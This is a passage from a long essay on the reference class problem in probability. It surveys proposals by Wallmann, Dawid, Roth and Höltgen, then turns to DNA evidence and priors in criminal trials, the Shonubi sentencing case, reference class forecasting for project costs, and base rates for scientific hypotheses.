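A more serious problem is that lawyers can search for a class that suits them. If the true rate is 1% everywhere, a class of 20 people has a 1.7% chance of containing two or more cases. A lawyer who looks through 100 separate classes of 20 has an 82% chance of finding at least one such class, and every one found will get a better AIC score than the town as a whole. AIC counts the rates in the final model but not the classes the lawyer tried and dropped. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* makes the general point that such criteria can't correct overfitting when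 people design a model after seeing the data or include many candidates without a good reason. A court that used Cheng's method would need to know how many classes each side's expert had tried.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, Franklin (2010) replied to Cheng by proposing methods that select relevant attributes instead of comparing predefined classes. These methods suit cases like the tannery, where the doctor knows many facts about the man and needs to find out which affect his risk, but the result still depends on which facts somebody recorded.

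Some institutions already choose classes for practical purposes. The Kent post cites 2011 guidance from NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for the NHS. The guidance recommended one kind of first drug for high blood pressure to most people under 55, and another to people over 55 and to black people of African or Caribbean origin of any age. These groups only have to be good enough for choosing a first drug, and none of them is homogeneous in Salmon's sense.

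### Wallmann on narrowness and precision

AIC can jump from one rate to another when the evidence changes slightly, and Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, finds the same fault in the rules of Kyburg and Teng. Suppose the rate in a broad class is 20%, and we know only that the rate in a narrower class is between 20% and 60%. Their rules give 20%. If the broad rate were 19%, it would conflict with the narrower class's range, and the rules would give that whole range. The rules also treat every value in the range equally, although the range usually comes from a sample, which makes values near the middle more probable.

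Thorn's method for such cases considers every possible subset of the broad class. In Thorn's example, a company has 100 soldiers, of whom 25 are non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to its 10-member command unit, which has either 2 or 3 non-commissioned officers. Counting all the possible groups of 10 soldiers with 2 or 3 such officers gives Bill a 24.85% probability of being a non-commissioned officer. Wallmann then changes the numbers. Bill's probability is 26.6% if the unit has either 2 or 4 such officers, but 21.6% if it has either 2 or 6, so raising one of the possible rates can lower the answer.

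This happens because very few groups of 10 soldiers from the company contain 6 non-commissioned officers, so the method almost rules out that possibility. But nobody picked the command unit at random. People single out classes such as smokers or tannery workers because they suspect that membership makes a difference, and often it does. If 25% of 1,000 people have some property, 95% of possible groups of 100 have rates between 17% and 33%. Wallmann notes that real groups differ much more than this calculation implies. Smoking rates in the United States, for example, vary strongly with age, education and poverty.

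Wallmann therefore replaces the set of all subsets with the subclasses that people actually use when they make such inferences. How the rates vary among these subclasses is the "natural distribution", and it becomes the prior for the rate in the narrow class. Bayes' rule then combines it with the sample:

P(rate is v, given the sample) ∝ p*(v) × P(sample, given that the rate is v)

Here p*(v) is the share of such subclasses with rate v, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. If 8 people in a sample of 16 have the property, for example, a rate of 50% becomes much more probable relative to a rate of 10%. The probability for the individual is the average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability. The broad class matters when the sample is small and loses influence as the sample grows.

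This is shrinkage with a prior of any shape, and the shape can matter as much as the average. Suppose that 95% of the classes that doctors single out have a disease rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% have a rate of 10.5%. The average is still 1%. Finding 2 cases among 20 tannery workers raises the probability that the tannery is one of the exceptional classes from 5% to 78%, so the man's prior is 8.3%, compared with 2.5% under the earlier weight of 100.

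Wallmann leaves open how to find the natural distribution, though the paper suggests two ways. Researchers could collect actual inferences and record the rates in the subclasses people used, or they could assume reasonable properties, such as that the average rate in the subclasses equals the rate in the broad class. I see this as the main gap in the proposal, because someone has to decide which past inferences are similar enough to count, which is Efron's question of relevance again.

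### Two risk scores for one patient

Many doctors now get a probability from a statistical model that uses a patient's age, blood pressure and other facts. Nobody has to pick a reference class, but rival models can disagree about the same person. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three established scores for the risk of coronary heart disease. Guidelines recommended aspirin for people at high risk but not for those at low risk, and for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Chang and colleagues argue that this is another form of the reference class problem.

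*On Individual Risk*, by the statistician Philip Dawid (2014), concludes that no objective individual risk exists for a patient's scores to match. One of Dawid's examples is Karl, a student who is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from the share of his other exams that he fails, or from the share of other students who fail statistics. These usually differ, and neither uses everything we know. We could also imagine Karl taking the exam repeatedly, and use his long-run failure rate. But if each failure damages his confidence and makes the next one more likely, that rate depends partly on his luck in the early attempts, so it can't tell us his risk on the first attempt.

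Adding more detail doesn't clearly help. Dawid considers a "deep" risk, the figure we would reach by conditioning on everything about a person. We have little evidence that these figures converge as we add facts. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might turn a probability of one half into 0 or 1.

Dawid then reverses the problem by starting with individual forecasts and testing them on groups. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and so on for her other forecasts. This test alone is weak, because a forecaster who always says 50% passes it if it rains every other day. Dawid therefore requires the forecasts to match the outcomes on every set of days that someone could pick out with the available information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters use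 the same information and both pass this stricter test, their forecasts must converge in the long run.

This comes close to defining an individual risk, but it has three limits. The agreement holds only in the long run, so we could change the forecast for any one person without failing the test. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass. The forecasts also depend on the information used, so a forecaster with better instruments would have different correct values. Dawid advises forecasters to use everything they know to state the odds at which they would bet, and to let others check a long record of these forecasts against what happened.

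### Reconciling two models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how two people with rival models can use their disagreement to improve them. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than some tolerance, such as 0.05.
2. Split these people into those for whom model A gives the higher number and those for whom model B does.
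3. In each group, compare the observed rate with each model's average prediction.
4. Find the largest error, taking into account both the size of the gap and the size of the group. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in the group by the gap.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than the tolerance for only a small share of people.

Suppose model A gives each person in a group a 0.2 probability of some outcome and model B gives each of them 0.4. The models are 0.2 apart, so at least one must be wrong about the group's average by 0.1 or more. In the records, 38% of the group had the outcome, so model A is too low by 0.18 and we raise its predictions for this group to 0.38.

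This improves model A by an amount we can calculate. Its mean squared error is the average of the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. At 0.2 the error within the group is

0.38 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.62 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.2680.

At 0.38 the same calculation gives 0.2356, which is lower by 0.0324, or 0.18 squared. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, the model's error over the whole population falls by 0.00324. Model B was off by only 0.02, so we leave it unchanged, and the two models now differ by 0.02.

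The procedure must end, because every correction lowers a model's error by at least a fixed amount and the error can't go below zero. Roth and colleagues prove that the final models are at least as accurate as the originals and differ from each other by more than the tolerance for less than a chosen share of the population. The check needs data that neither side used to build its model. The amount doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, but it grows quickly as the chosen share gets smaller. For a share of 5%, the procedure needs very roughly 400 times as much data as measuring the rate in a single class of that size.

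So two people who accept the same data can't both keep well-fitted models that disagree about a large part of the population. Chang and colleagues propose using the procedure on models that predict how much a medical treatment will help different patients. The procedure also allows later challenges. Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable" model that comes with its own test data. Anyone can name a group where they think the model is wrong, and the model changes if the group and the error are both large enough.

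The guarantee is that the models will agree, not that their probabilities are true. Roth and colleagues compare a place where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose at random, before time began, which half of the days would be wet. Someone who knows only the dates and the past weather can't tell these places apart. Two models that both predict a 50% chance of rain agree perfectly, although every true probability in the second place is 0 or 1.

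The models can also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% for whom the models differ, who isn't comforted by their agreement about everyone else. They reply that such cases are rare enough for an institution to send them to a panel of experts, or to use whichever prediction is better for the person. That seems a good policy, but it doesn't tell us Kasey's probability.

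Agreement between the two models across the population also guarantees less about small classes. Suppose the models agree within 1 point for 99% of the population. Their average predictions for a class containing a fifth of the population can then differ by at most 6 points. But the 20 tannery workers are only 0.1% of the town, so they could all be among the other 1%, and the models' figures for them could differ by any amount.

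Two models can give similar probabilities and still lead to different decisions. After the correction above, model A gives 0.38 and model B gives 0.40. Doctors who treat everyone above 0.39 would treat the whole group if they used model B and no one in it if they used model A. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues have extended the procedure to make the models agree on the best action as well as on the prediction.

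### Probabilities as model predictions

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which includes a way of describing the case and a rule for turning that description into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Höltgen thinks she was right to treat the 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that other methods could give other numbers.

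Even gambling odds depend on how the game is described. The usual roulette odds treat the wheel as perfectly random, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better.

On this view, predictions are useful when they are calibrated on the sets that matter for a decision. This means that, on each of those sets, the predicted chances add up to the number of events that happen. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet causes 3. It is best to take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above 25% and on the days below it, we can work out the total annoyance in advance, although we can't say which days will be wet. We don't need to ask whether any day had a "true" chance of rain. We choose a method that is guaranteed to be calibrated on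 the sets we care about, instead of looking for the right reference class.

Höltgen also explains why a method's good record is evidence about the future. If a method's average error over a large population is 0.2, then at most about 11% of all samples of 200 cases would have an error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. A method that has done well on a large sample is therefore probably good for the whole population, if the sample is representative.

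This is a good answer to the question of what Smith's or Jolie's probability "really" is, and it fits Hájek's view that there is no further fact to find. It answers the practical question less well. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to the related idea that a risk score calibrated within each group means the same thing for everyone. Advocates of that idea assume, without argument, that the groups they checked are the ones that matter for the individual.

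In the tannery example, one method gives every resident of the town a probability of 1%. Another gives former tannery workers 10% and everyone else 0.99%. Both correctly predict 200 cases in total, and each is calibrated within every group to which it gives a single number. Someone planning the town's hospital budget can use either. The doctor wants a method that is calibrated on former tannery workers. The second method is, but only on the 20 workers in the records, who are too few to show that it will hold for the next 20. Höltgen accepts that more informative predictions are harder to calibrate, which restates the conflict between narrowness and precision.

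Höltgen is also cautious about rare, serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. Nobody can count on calibration over so few cases, so it may be better to give a range instead of a single number and to avoid risks. For the tannery worker, a positive test raises a prior of 1% to 10% to a probability of 15% to 67%. If the treatment is dangerous, the doctor would probably do better to order a different kind of test than to keep arguing about his reference class.

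## One-off cases in court and in forecasting

The doctor in the tannery example could count the town's residents because the town kept a register. A court trying someone for murder has no register of the people who might have done it, so someone has to decide whom to count as a possible culprit before there is a base rate. A government planning a railway has plenty of old projects to count, but it must decide which are similar enough to the new one to include.

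### Who could have done it

Suppose one person killed a shopkeeper and left blood at the scene, and the blood's DNA profile matches the defendant's. Forensic scientists report a random match probability of 1 in a million, which is the chance that an unrelated person who didn't leave the blood would match anyway. There is no other evidence.

If the killing happened on an island and only its 1,000 inhabitants could have left the blood, each has a prior of 1 in 1,000. We expect only 0.001 innocent matches among the other 999, so the blood is almost certainly the defendant's. In a city of a million people, the prior is 1 in a million and we expect one innocent match. The defendant is then one of about two people who match, and the probability that the blood is his is 50%. In general, with n possible sources and a random match probability of m, the probability is

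1 / [1 + (n − 1)m]

if the true source is certain to match and everyone in the set starts with the same prior.

| Random match probability | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (a partial profile) | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99.0% |

The choice between the island and the city hardly matters with a full profile but can decide the case with a partial one. All these figures concern who left the blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) warns against reading them as probabilities of guilt, since the defendant may have left the blood innocently, for instance by cutting his hand in the shop that morning.

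The same entry describes how lawyers on both sides misuse such figures. Suppose 5% of people share a blood type found at the scene. A prosecutor who concludes that a matching defendant is 95% likely to be the source has ignored the prior. A defence lawyer in a town of 10,000 may call the match worthless because 500 people share the blood type, but it raises the defendant's probability of being the source from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. If the police had already narrowed the suspects to 100 people, the match would raise that probability to 17%.

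Searching a DNA database also shrinks the set of possible sources, by ruling out the people in it who don't match. In 2008 a search of 338,000 profiles linked John Puckett to traces from a woman raped in 1972. The profile occurs in about 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men. A defence expert multiplied this by the size of the database to get a chance of about 1 in 3 that somebody in it would match, and argued that the match was weak evidence. But the question was whether Puckett was the source, and the search had ruled out everyone else in the database. Suppose 2 million men could have left the traces, including all the men in the database. The match alone would give a 35% probability that Puckett was the source, and eliminating the other 337,999 men raises it to 40%. If those men were too young to have committed a crime in 1972, eliminating them would change nothing.

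### The opportunity prior

Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2019), in *The Opportunity Prior*, propose a rule for choosing the set. It contains everyone who had the same or a better opportunity to commit the crime as the defendant, meaning everyone who was at least as close to it in place and time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the area and period within which the crime certainly took place.
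2. Find the closest point to this, in place and time, at which the defendant certainly was.
3. Extend the area and period just far enough to include that point.
4. Count the people in this "extended crime scene". If there are n of them, including the defendant, the prior is 1/n.

Suppose someone attacked a night porter in an office building between 2 and 3 am, and the defendant admits to being in a bar 500 metres away at 2.15. If 400 people were within 500 metres during that hour, his prior probability of being the attacker is 1 in 400. Fibres from the attacker's coat match the defendant's coat and would match the coats of 1 in 1,000 other people, which raises his probability to 71%. If a camera instead shows him inside the building, where there were ten people, the prior is 1 in 10 and the fibres raise it to 99%. The prosecutor can't then use the footage as further evidence of his presence,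 because the prior already accounts for it.

The 1 in 400 prior comes close to a base-rate prior, because someone could in principle count the 400 people, and exactly one of them is the attacker. But nobody drew the defendant from them at random, so giving each person an equal probability is an assumption. The 1 in 1,000 figure also has to hold for people near the building at that hour. If the coat is part of a uniform that local night workers wear, far more than 1 in 1,000 people there will match.

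An earlier version of *The Opportunity Prior* restricts the rule to crimes that certainly happened and involved one offender and one victim. The rule couldn't have helped in the British case of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons died suddenly, because the dispute was whether anyone had killed them. An expert put the chance of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million by assuming that the deaths were independent. On the same doubtful assumption, the Stanford entry puts the chance that a mother kills two babies at about 1 in 100 million, which makes natural deaths 1.37 times as probable as murder. The jury heard only the expert's figure and convicted her. An appeal court later reversed the conviction.

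Dahlman's talk *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence* raises two legal objections to any prior of 1/n. Courts must treat defendants equally, but n varies from case to case, so two defendants facing the same evidence would start from different priors. Courts also can't know n as firmly as criminal proof requires.

Dahlman helped to write the paper on the opportunity prior but has since explored a "presumed prior", which is the same number for every defendant. Dahlman and Kolflaath argue in *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior, and Bizarre Consequences* (2024) that a prior that depends on location is arbitrary, because a judge could take the relevant area to be the street, the borough or the county. The opportunity prior leaves less room for such choices because the defendant's closest known position fixes the boundary, although somebody still has to decide which evidence of his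 position is certain.

A presumed prior also gives strange results. Ronald Meester and Lonneke Stevens describe a suspect whose partial DNA profile matches with a likelihood ratio of 2,000. A presumed prior of 1% gives a posterior of 95.3%, but about 8,500 people in the Netherlands would match equally well, and each would get 95.3% if tried separately. A prior based on the Dutch population of 17 million gives each of them a posterior of 0.012%. Dahlman and Kolflaath reply that this is no better, since 9,000 matches at 0.012% add up to 106%. But the excess comes from rounding, and 8,500 matches at the unrounded probability add up to 100%, as they must when one set contains everybody.

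Their next example is better. With a likelihood ratio of 350 million, the Dutch suspect's probability is 95%. A matching person elsewhere in Europe, judged against Europe's 740 million people, gets 32%. The two probabilities add up to 127% because the calculation uses two universal sets for one crime. If Europe is the set for both people, each gets 32%. So the example is a good reason to choose the set before looking at who the suspect is.

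Dahlman and Kolflaath also argue that such totals don't matter, because the presumption of innocence applies separately in each trial. That may be a sound legal rule, but a judge can no longer use a posterior calculated this way to estimate how often convictions on such evidence would be mistaken.

A court can also try several priors. *Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* proposes that jurors acquit if doubt would remain under at least one reasonable prior. By this standard, the full profile in the table above leaves no reasonable doubt under either prior, but the partial profile leaves some under at least one. Jurors would still have to agree on which priors are reasonable. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, do not consider the lack of counted frequencies an insurmountable obstacle, because they regard a prior as a statement of what the decision-maker knows.

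### United States v. Shonubi

In December 1991, customs officers at New York's JFK Airport arrested Charles Shonubi, a toll collector who had just returned from Nigeria. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. Passport and work records showed seven earlier trips. Under the federal guidelines, his sentence depended on the total he had smuggled, but nobody had weighed the heroin from those earlier trips.

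The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. The court of appeals demanded "specific evidence" of the earlier quantities and sent the case back. Weinstein then turned to statisticians (*United States v. Shonubi*, 1995). The government's expert, David Boyum, had customs data on 117 Nigerian heroin swallowers whom officers caught at JFK between Shonubi's first and last trips. They carried an average of 432 grams. Boyum had a computer pick seven of these amounts at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. In 99% of the runs the total was above 2,090 grams.

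The defence's expert, Michael Finkelstein, thought these figures were too high. Smugglers probably learn to swallow more with practice, and officers may be more likely to catch those who carry a lot. One of the court's own experts, David Schum, packed a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons and concluded that smuggling this way takes practice. He assumed that Shonubi began with the smallest amount any of the 117 smugglers had carried and worked up to 427.4 grams. This gave totals of 1,479 or 1,930 grams for all eight trips, depending on how quickly Shonubi improved. Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With an increase for lying in court, the sentence was again 151 months.

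On the second appeal, Newman (1997) rejected this estimate in *United States v. Shonubi* because the data described what 117 other people had done. Weinstein had pointed out that even the 427.4 grams was an estimate, since a chemist had tested only four balloons and multiplied. Newman replied that those four were Shonubi's own. Finkelstein had noticed a difference that matters more statistically. The chemist chose the four balloons at random, but the 117 smugglers were not a random sample of all smugglers. They had all been caught, whereas Shonubi had not been caught on his seven earlier trips. The best reference class for those trips was undetected smuggling trips, for which nobody had records.

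The appeal court ordered a sentence based on 427.4 grams, and Shonubi received 97 months. Weinstein (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, called the shorter sentence just but found no basis in law for the "specific evidence" rule, because the federal rules generally admit any evidence that makes a relevant fact more or less probable.

Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001), in *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*, used the Shonubi case to argue that statistics about a class don't settle a probability for one defendant. Shonubi was a heroin courier, but he was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors smuggle very little heroin on average. Franklin would use every feature that the data show to be relevant, and he answers that toll collecting is irrelevant to how much a known courier carries. That seems right, and the harder choice was which kind of courier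 to compare Shonubi with, such as beginners or veterans.

In *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* (2007), Allen and Pardo extended the criticism from priors to likelihood ratios. The value of a DNA match depends on how common the profile is in some population, and no natural fact determines which population is the right one. They concluded that mathematical models have only limited use in explaining the value of evidence. In *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), Nance agreed that the problem is pervasive but denied that analysts had ever assumed a uniquely correct class. An expert can choose a class by judgement and defend it, and the other side can challenge it. Experts often report figures for several populations, although a California court in 2003 objected to a figure for Hispanics when nobody knew the culprit's race.

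### Verdicts on bare statistics

Suppose a video too grainy to identify anyone shows 24 of 25 prisoners attacking a guard while the other stands apart. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but most people would refuse to convict any of them. People are similarly reluctant in civil cases. *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) uses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's example of a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. Any given spectator probably didn't pay, so if that probability were enough to win, the organisers could sue all 1,000 and win every case.

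Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, explains the reluctance in terms of likelihoods. The 96% is a single base rate, and a court that relies on it is certain to convict the innocent prisoner, because the evidence would be the same whichever prisoner was innocent. In Bayesian terms, the court has a strong prior but no evidence that distinguishes one prisoner from another.

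Suppose a witness could identify each prisoner's role correctly 95% of the time. Relying on the witness would lead to 1.25 mistakes on average, compared with one if the court convicted everybody. But 1.2 of the witness's mistakes would be guilty men going free and only 0.05 would be wrongful convictions, while the one mistake in convicting everybody is a wrongful conviction. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, relying on the witness is much better.

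Defenders of statistical evidence reply that all evidence depends on reference classes. Ross notes that we could assess an eyewitness by how often similar witnesses are mistaken, and psychologists have found that eyewitnesses are often unreliable. This answers the claim that evidence about groups is defective. When there is no witness, the nine-to-one weighting favours conviction, because convicting all 25 means one wrongful conviction, which counts as 9 units of harm, while releasing them all frees 24 guilty people, which counts as 24.

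The refusal to convict therefore needs a reason beyond the expected harm from mistakes. One is deterrence, since a prisoner who expects to be convicted either way gains nothing by staying out of the attack. Kotsoglou's reason is respect for personal autonomy, which makes the demand for specific evidence a political and moral choice. Such reasons can justify a rule for verdicts without changing the 96%, which someone betting on a prisoner's guilt would still be right to use. Courts also don't apply the rule consistently. In 2008, a Missouri court held that a DNA match can support a guilty verdict on its own if it is rare enough.

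### The outside view

Forecasters can often find past cases but tend not to look for them. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people focus on the particular case and neglect the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. They proposed moving intuitive forecasts toward the average of those outcomes. Suppose a publisher's novels sell 5,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 15,000. If the editor's past guesses have a correlation of 0.3 with actual sales, the forecast should be only 30% of the way from the average to the guess, or 8,000 copies. This is shrinkage again, with the correlation as the weight.

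Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo later called the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. Their 1993 example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. The members' estimates of the time needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked one member, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had done, the expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. The expert's own estimate had been in the 18-to-30-month range, although he knew how such teams had done.

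### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for budgets. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects, and found average overruns of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, after inflation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the planned one.
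2. List their overruns in order, to see what share of projects stayed within each percentage.
3. Decide how much risk of overspending is acceptable, and add the matching percentage to the planner's estimate.

Under British guidance from 2004, rail planners were to add 40% to their cost estimate if they would accept a 50% risk of overspending, and 57% if they would accept only a 20% risk. Edinburgh's tram line was the first project to use the method. Its planners estimated a base cost of £255 million, or about £320 million with their own allowance for contingencies. Adding 57% to the base estimate gave £400 million. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, and cost £776 million. Inflation explains part of the gap, but the £400 million forecast was still far too low, though closer than the planners' own.

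One project is a poor test, since a forecast with a 20% risk should fail one time in five. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke ran a broader comparison in 2016, using data from real projects. Reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration better than simulations of the project's separate tasks and better than projections from its progress so far. This supports the method where records of similar projects exist, but is weaker evidence for the largest projects, which have few precedents. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that the size of Flyvbjerg's overruns depends on the starting point. An overrun looks larger when measured from an early estimate than from the signed contract, because the plans often change in between. So the projects in the class must match the new one in their stage of planning as well as their type.

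### Picking the class that suits

When a dispute has no official list of past cases, each side can pick its own. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post by taw on the forum LessWrong, gives climate science as an example. If it belongs to the class "mainstream science", its findings are probably right and its critics probably wrong. If it belongs to "highly politicised science", the chance of serious error looks much higher. One commenter objected that taw's examples of politicised science were one-sided, which shows that the choice of cases can determine the answer. Another suggested intersecting the proposed classes. That would help if the intersection had enough cases, but narrower classes usually have fewer, which makes their estimates less precise.

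Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, complained in 2010 that people used the phrase "outside view" to end arguments. He accepted the method where the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other, as with students estimating when they will finish an essay. Otherwise, several classes may fit equally badly. Deciding whether the new case is similar enough is the same judgement of exchangeability that the two doctors had to make about John Smith. Daniel Kokotajlo added in 2021 that forecasters were applying the phrase to almost anything, including loose analogies and trust in experts, and advised them to name the method they were using. That seems good advice, because the evidence for reference class forecasting comes from counted cases and doesn't carry over to an analogy with one past event.

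Fixing the reference class beforehand prevents people from choosing one for the answer it gives. The British railway percentages were fixed this way, and the opportunity prior also sets its rule before anyone names a suspect. The project data are evidence that a class of real precedents can forecast well, but they don't show that a class chosen in advance forecasts better than one chosen later by an honest expert. Fixing the class also doesn't correct a bad choice, as in Edinburgh, where the chosen class gave an estimate that was hundreds of millions of pounds too low.

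**Averaging several classes** gives a forecast whose squared error is never larger than the average of the classes' squared errors. If one class predicts a 20% overrun, another predicts 45% and the true figure is 30%, the squared errors are 100 and 225, while the average forecast of 32.5% has a squared error of 6.25. But averaging is wrong when each class provides separate evidence. Fred smokes and has high cholesterol, and averaging the 9% rate for smokers with the 15% rate for people with high cholesterol gives 12%, less than the rate for high cholesterol alone. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that began in 2011, researchers got better results by averaging many people's probabilities and then moving the average further from 50%, as we would expect if different people held different pieces of evidence.

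**Scoring past choices** has the most direct support. The same tournament scored forecasters on hundreds of questions, and those with the best scores in one year mostly stayed ahead in the next, so past scores can be used to identify whose judgement to trust. Brief training that included looking for comparison classes improved accuracy by roughly 6 to 11%, though it also taught other techniques. Scoring needs many similar questions with known answers. A railway ministry can check its classes against its next fifty projects, but the judges in Shonubi's case could not check theirs because nobody ever learned how much heroin he had carried on his first seven trips.

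## Whether scientific hypotheses have base rates

Just as a railway ministry can look up what its past projects cost, a scientist with a new drug could try to find out what fraction of previously tested drugs worked. If 10% did, perhaps the prior for the new drug should be 10%. Several well-known arguments about the reliability of published research depend on figures like this one. Critics reply that a hypothesis has no base rate because it isn't a member of a population the way a patient is.

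### A significant result as a positive test

The argument treats a statistical test like the town's medical test. The P value of a study is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if P is below 5%, so the false positive rate, the share of studies of useless drugs that give a significant result, is about 5%. The power of a study is the probability of a significant result if the effect is real, and corresponds to a medical test's sensitivity. Researchers often plan for 80% power.

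Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and 100 of them are true. They get 80 significant results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones, so 80/125, or 64%, of the significant results are correct. The likelihood ratio is 80%/5% = 16, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become posterior odds of 16 to 9.

John Ioannidis used this kind of calculation in a 2005 paper, *Why most published research findings are false*, and suggested different priors for different kinds of research. Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, lists some of them. The last column below assumes 80% power throughout.

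| Kind of research | Ioannidis's prior | Probability that a significant result is true |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 1/6 to 1/2 | 76% to 94% |
| Meta-analysis | 1/4 to 2/3 | 84% to 97% |
| Exploratory study of disease risks | 1/11 | 62% |
| Discovery research with massive testing | 1/1,001 | 1.6% |

With a more realistic power of 20% for discovery research, Autzen gets 0.4% instead of 1.6%.

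Autzen calls these priors "empirically motivated", meaning that they reflect a reasonable view about which kinds of hypothesis deserve more belief. They do not come from counts. The prior depends on the method of study, which is odd because pooling trials can't make a drug more likely to work. Autzen's explanation is that people rarely do a meta-analysis until several studies already support the hypothesis, so the prior is an informal posterior. In Llewelyn's terms it is a non-base-rate prior. If the studies that raised the prior to 2/3 are the same ones that the meta-analysis pools, they are counted twice in the 97%.

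The 64% also describes all significant results together, including those with very small P values. In a comment on *High error rates in discussions of error rates* (2016), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, a defender of the diagnostic view (apparently the pharmacologist David Colquhoun) considers a single study with P = 0.047. The probability that its finding is false is at least 26% if the prior is 50%, and 76% if the prior is 10%. The evidence is weak because a study with 80% power would usually give a much smaller P value if the effect were real.

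The commenter never allows a prior above 50%, arguing that no journal would accept a discovery whose justification assumed it was probably true. That rule is sensible for persuading a sceptical editor, but it isn't an estimate of how often hypotheses are true. If a drug has already succeeded in five good trials, the prior probability that it works should be above 50%.

### Howson, Mayo and Achinstein

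The philosopher Colin Howson argued that classical statistics, which uses significance tests without priors, commits the base-rate fallacy. Dethier's *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* sets out Howson's argument with a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that is wrong 5% of the time for both the ill and the well. A randomly chosen person tests positive. A positive result is improbable if the person is well, so the classical statistician should apparently reject the hypothesis that the person is well. But the probability that the person is ill is only 1.9%. Howson concluded that the classical rules are "demonstrably unsound".

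Mayo replied that classical statisticians wouldn't use a significance test here. The person was randomly selected from a population, so the disease's prevalence is a legitimate prior even for someone who thinks probabilities are frequencies, and Bayes' rule is the right tool. Significance tests are for hypotheses without such a prior, like the hypothesis that a drug lowers blood pressure.

Dethier agrees with Mayo about this. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, who founded the classical methods, all made this distinction, and modern textbooks apply tests to claims about a population, not about one person drawn from it. Dethier compares Howson's argument to calling logic unsound because of what it implies for strings of symbols that aren't sentences.

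Howson anticipated the reply and objected that probability theory lets us treat any hypothesis as a random variable with the values "true" and "false". Dethier accepts that the mathematics doesn't separate the two kinds of case, but describes two other ways to justify separating them. A strict frequentist can say that a hypothesis has no probability unless some repeatable process produced it. A more moderate statistician can say that a prior is acceptable in science only when there is enough information for others to agree on it. Pearson held something like the moderate view. He and Neyman knew that prior information mattered, but thought it "so rarely possible to give sure numerical values" that they looked for another approach.

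If the strict frequentist is right, data on past hypotheses can supply a prior for a new one only if the new one also came from some repeatable process. On the moderate view, enough good data could supply a prior.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein accepted that classical statistics might avoid the fallacy but asked whether it gives us what we want from evidence. He thought we want a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that a hypothesis can pass a demanding test and still be improbable. Mayo answered that scientists want to know how well a hypothesis has been probed, meaning whether it has passed tests that it would probably have failed if false.

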